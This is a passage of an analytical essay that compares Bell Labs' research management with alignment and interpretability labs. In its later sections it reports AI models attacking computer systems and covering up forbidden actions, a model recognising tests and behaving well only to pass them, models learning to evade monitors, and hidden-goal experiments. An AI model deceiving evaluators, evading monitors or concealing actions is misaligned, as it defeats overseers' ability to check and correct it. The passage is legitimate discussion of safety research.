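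The Depression job market, which Gertner also mentions, helped Kelly too. Invention & Technology quotes the historian William Manchester, who wrote that there were only four research openings for physicists in the country in 1937. That seems too low, given how many Kelly was hiring, but people who were there also remembered a shortage. Pierce was "glad to have a job". Jansky and a colleague discussed a teaching post in 1936 and decided they were better off at Bell Labs, even on Depression pay. Kelly could therefore hire people who would have had several offers twenty years later. By then start-ups were giving scientists a chance to get rich, and Shockley himself had left in 1955.

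A shortage of jobs doesn't explain why every physicist joined Bell Labs, since Bardeen and Anderson came when demand for physicists was rising. But by then Bell Labs had a reputation, which it owed partly to the people it had hired during the Depression.

Solid-state physics was also ready for a breakthrough. Alan Wilson, a British physicist, had published a theory of semiconductors in 1931 that contained most of what the transistor's inventors needed. Bell Labs staff taught themselves the new physics, some of them in the free time they had when the Depression cut their working week to four days. In Germany, Robert Pohl made a crystal amplifier in 1938, though it wasn't practical. A strong team will look well managed under many systems if it enters a field just as the theory and the materials become available. Good timing is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because the researchers'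 freest decades were also the early decades of solid-state physics.

### After the breakup

The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 is a poor test because it changed too much at once. AT&T lost its local telephone companies, so Bell Labs lost part of the organisation that used its research. AT&T also had to compete, which made its money less secure. Either change could account for a decline in research.

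The 1990s show more clearly what happens when a company ties research more tightly to its business. In 1990 Penzias, by then vice-president for research, reorganised Bell Labs to respond to near-term business needs, and a second reorganisation followed in 1995. Robert Dynes, a superconductivity expert who had left, said good research had once been enough, but the important yardstick was now "its relevance for the company's business". Charles Shank left after Bell Labs eliminated the electronics laboratory he headed. He thought the key to its success had been a stable, long-term commitment of resources.

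Both men had reason to resent the changes. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* argued at the end of the decade that the laboratory had returned to the forefront of industrial research and was "hungrier, faster on its feet". But it also reported that the laboratory had scaled back fundamental science. Kelly had chosen fields based on the needs of the telephone business and then waited years for results. His successors wanted to see a use much sooner, which would have made it hard to justify two years of work on semiconductors with no device promised.

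### Misses and forgotten projects

Historians of Bell Labs concentrate on its successes, but the same system also produced failures such as the Picturephone and missed large opportunities in its own fields. Engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit in 1958, and Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, was a US Defense Department project. Poor problem choice doesn't explain all of these misses, since the 1956 consent decree kept AT&T out of the computer business.

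Nelson warned that one case could not support confident generalisation, and the case he had picked, the transistor, was already famous. In 1945 Bell Labs managers set up two other basic research groups alongside Shockley's, one under Fisk to study the dynamics of electrons and one under Dean Wooldridge to study physical electronics. These groups were backed by the same monopoly and presumably had much the same freedom. A study of what they chose to work on, and what came of it, would be a fairer test of Bell Labs' methods than another history of the transistor.

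*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) uses a larger sample from later companies, comparing the scientific papers of listed American firms from 1990 to 2012 with their patents. Only 7 per cent of the papers were cited directly by the same firm's patents. Another 33 per cent were linked indirectly, because the firm's patents cited work by outside scientists that built on them. The remaining 60 per cent had neither link. Many uses of research don't show up in patents, but given these figures, Fisk's confidence looks optimistic for an ordinary company, especially one that cannot wait for outsiders to develop its results.

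## How far the lesson carries over to AI alignment labs

Bell Labs researchers worked for the same group of companies that would make and use their inventions. Alignment research has several possible users with different interests, and some of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. Whether Bell Labs' methods would suit alignment labs depends largely on who would use the labs' research.

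### Three possible users

The nearest equivalent of Bell Labs is a research team inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops methods and data for training the company's model, Claude. Another Anthropic team studies what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), and for years its main aim was to understand them completely. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

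Lindsey gives practical reasons why the company's immediate needs now have much more influence on what the team studies. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and somebody has to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise.

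Working inside a developer also gives researchers access to its models and training data. For Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an interpretability team took a Gemini model that had completed only the first stage of training and put it through the second, using Google's own data. They found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from these two stages, not from later reinforcement learning (training by reward). The result surprised them, and they said it would inform their future work. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Google's help.

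Goodfire, an independent interpretability company, took a different path, in which the research came first and a possible user appeared later. Many researchers believed that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and must be untangled before anyone can read them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that after many months of studying neurons he thinks the field misread its main evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can concisely describe what neurons in language models do and predict when they will fire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That interest doesn't mean OpenAI has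 used the research, but this is roughly what defenders of open-ended work hope will happen.

Independent non-profits depend on donors instead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that Redwood Research and Apollo Research try to give staff the freedom of a university without its slowness. But much of the field's money comes from a few funders, who can therefore influence which problems researchers work on without giving orders. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, partly blames grantmakers for what he considers too much interest in one kind of interpretability. Developers do use some of the non-profits' work. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, names Apollo among the outside groups that tested Gemini 3.

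A government body can be both a user and a funder. The UK AI Security Institute tests developers' models, and Lindsey says his team helped investigate an incident during the institute's cybersecurity tests. In 2025 the institute also opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. Applicants propose their own questions within listed fields, which include complexity theory and game theory. This is close to circumscribed freedom, except that the freedom ends when the grant does. Developers sometimes fund outsiders in a similar way. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners offered $10 million for research on the safety of interactions among many AI systems.

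### How long to explore

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned towards practical problems a year before Anthropic's. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra models trained to break a network's activity into separate, understandable features. They judged their progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant for safety. The method mostly disappointed researchers on practical tasks, such as classifying unfamiliar data reliably, though it was good at revealing things they had not thought to look for.

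The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover it. Projects can still begin with curiosity, but researchers should choose a setting that resembles future systems and set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, after which anyone without a convincing test should move on or extend the limit once.

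Nanda and colleagues also describe a looser approach in Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Its researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, exploring the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot adopts. They eventually found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. They only then had something practical to test, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a test. They credit the group's good judgement and its early access to new models, where much is left to find, and doubt that many of their readers have the same advantages.

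Two weeks is very short by Bell Labs standards, since the transistor group worked for about two years without pressure for practical results. The comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher can often run an experiment on a language model much faster than a physicist could prepare a new crystal. But the Assistant project needed more than two weeks, so the limit would probably have stopped some good work even at the speed of AI research.

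In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected more broadly that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had also driven progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo's examples, like the transistor, are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often curiosity leads nowhere.

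*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen practical measure. It concedes that it is hard to win support for a slow, uncertain effort to understand models when people expect powerful AI soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI makes a fuller case for that effort in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks they can get it by testing their explanations directly. For example, if they believe that a few components of a model produce some behaviour, they can disable the rest and see whether the behaviour remains.

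Gao sees real progress by this measure. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team used small models it had built to be easy to interpret, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests.

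Both sides therefore want tests, but they disagree about whether a test has to involve a safety problem or only has to show that researchers have understood something. Goodfire's work gives Gao's side some support. DeepMind's practical tests showed that sparse autoencoders were less useful than people had hoped. After months of studying neurons, Cammarata suggested that researchers may not have needed to untangle the networks at all, which would help explain that result. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, open-ended study found a mistaken assumption that the practical tests missed.

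### Where telephony and alignment differ

Telephone engineers could measure static, count broken cables and add up repair bills. Alignment researchers want to prevent failures in systems that do not exist yet, and even a good test result can mislead them. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. According to Nanda et al., the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team then altered the model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 per cent.

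This example also suggests a reply, because a model that behaves differently under test used to be a worry about the future, and by 2025 researchers had a real case to study. They now have more, including the attacks and cover-ups on Lindsey's list. Still, a proxy task is a weaker guide than a field trial. Bell Labs could try new equipment on working telephone lines, but nobody can try a safety method on models that don't exist yet. Nanda and his colleagues also warn that researchers can get good at the proxy task without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector might catch only the models that write "I should lie now".

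The case for theory that no present user wants begins with Gao's argument that people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A commenter on his essay adds that if developers train a model to satisfy a monitor, the model may learn to evade it, which could limit any tool based on partial understanding. Another commenter thinks complete understanding is probably impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, but still wants the research to continue because it is more likely to apply to very different systems in the future. A developer with a launch next month has little reason to pay for this research, so charities and governments probably have to.

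The financial incentives also differ. AT&T usually gained when its telephones worked better, although it sometimes delayed new technology to protect its earlier investments. An AI developer may lose months of sales if its own researchers find a serious fault before a launch. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". He is one anonymous source, but his account is plausible. The pressure he describes resembles the way Bell Labs steered people without giving orders, except that it steers researchers away from the problem.

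OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how quickly a developer's support can weaken. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. After resigning, Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. AT&T, by contrast, paid when Mervin Kelly threatened to resign from Bell Labs over money.

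Developers do have some interest in learning bad news about their models, because a model that attacks other people's computers is also a commercial problem. They sometimes publish such news too. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's, and he reports a similar problem with Claude.

Outside pressure may also help. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could become important users of alignment research, since they don't directly lose money when a launch is delayed. But the companies will pay them, and the agreement is voluntary. The new teams may also spend their time checking compliance, which would leave the research question unresolved.

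Bell Labs also had much more time. It began testing a cellular network thirty years after the first memo. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. If he is right, research that takes ten years to produce results will be too late. Nanda and his co-authors particularly value work that could be useful within two to five years, though they think frequent feedback would speed up research even if they had twenty years.

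Three years would still allow some exploration. Bardeen and Brattain had a transistor less than two years after they began to study surface states. Making it reliable took longer, but developers can put a software method into use much faster than Western Electric could refit a factory. AI systems may also do much of the research soon, in which case people could usefully prepare the questions now. And Christiano was describing a risk, not a fixed date, so if the danger comes later than he fears, researchers would regret having dropped every long project. These are good reasons to keep a minority of researchers on slow work, but not to assign everybody to it.

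### A 40-person lab as an illustration

No study appears to have measured how much autonomy researchers in AI safety organisations have, or whether more of it leads to better work. *Embedding or bridging* (Fu and Ding, 2026) examined 489,409 papers that use AI in other sciences and found that no single way of organising the work was best on every measure. But it compared papers by their authors' departments, which doesn't show who chose the problem, and the papers are not about AI safety. A founder who copies Bell Labs is therefore guessing. The lab described here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

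An independent lab with 30 researchers, three systems engineers and seven people who run the computers and the office would be large for this field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability.

Under the lab's first rule, researchers choose their own problems within three fields, such as detecting deception, monitoring models and the theory of how training shapes a model's goals. If each researcher explores for two months a year before having to show a test, the lab spends five researcher-years on exploration, and much of that will produce nothing. Limiting each researcher to one two-week exploration would take little more than one researcher-year in total, but it would cut off projects like the one on the Assistant. The lab also has to turn away excellent applicants who want to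 work on something else. If its leaders pick the wrong fields, the freedom to choose problems within them is worth much less.

The second rule is that nobody may refuse a colleague's request for help. If each researcher spends half a day a week on this, it takes the time of three full-time researchers, and most of the requests will probably go to the few people who know the most. At Bell Labs such requests often came from staff building equipment for the network, but in a lab with no product they would come mainly from other researchers. The lab could also require its researchers to help a developer's monitoring team or a government's testers, but then it would have even less of the protection from immediate problems that Narayanamurti and Tsao recommend.

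The lab has three systems engineers because Gilliam advises having at least one for every ten or so basic researchers. He thinks having none is almost certainly a mistake, and having someone do the job a day or two a week is a half-measure. The lab therefore pays three people who could have been doing research to learn where developers' monitoring fails, which tests no longer work and what a new method would cost to run. Bell's systems engineers could study their own company's repair bills, but these three need other companies to tell them about unreleased models, and they may have to sign agreements not to pass on what they learn.

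They would also have to find users. In *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, Gilliam considered a similar problem when he advised Answer.AI, a small AI company that had raised $10 million and, unlike Bell Labs, had no telephone network behind it. He suggested learning from Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the contractor mainly responsible for building the Arpanet. Several of the contractor's best-known projects began with someone who understood both the research and a customer's problems. In the early 1960s, for example, one of its staff proposed a hospital computer system to the National Institutes of Health.

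Together, the duty to help and the systems engineers take up six of the lab's 33 technical staff, or 18 per cent. The other 27 would have to produce about 22 per cent more value for the lab to break even. That seems possible if many researchers would otherwise choose problems that matter to nobody, but unlikely if most already choose well.

New recruits need more, as Pierce's unhappy start showed. Gilliam gives the example of Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric's research laboratory. On his first day, he was told to walk around and ask the applied staff about their projects. He could study anything he liked as long as it bore on one of their problems. He spent three years finding out why light bulbs went black, which led to a better bulb and to research that won him a Nobel Prize. The 40-person alignment lab could have each recruit spend a month with the systems engineers and the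 people they serve, though each recruit would lose a month of research.

These rules would suit theorists badly, because the systems engineers might find no one who wants the theorists' results. The lab could exempt five researchers from having to show a practical use and ask outside theorists to judge their work every year or two. It would then have no practical test for whether the theory was going nowhere, and would have to rely on reviewers who may share the researchers' assumptions.
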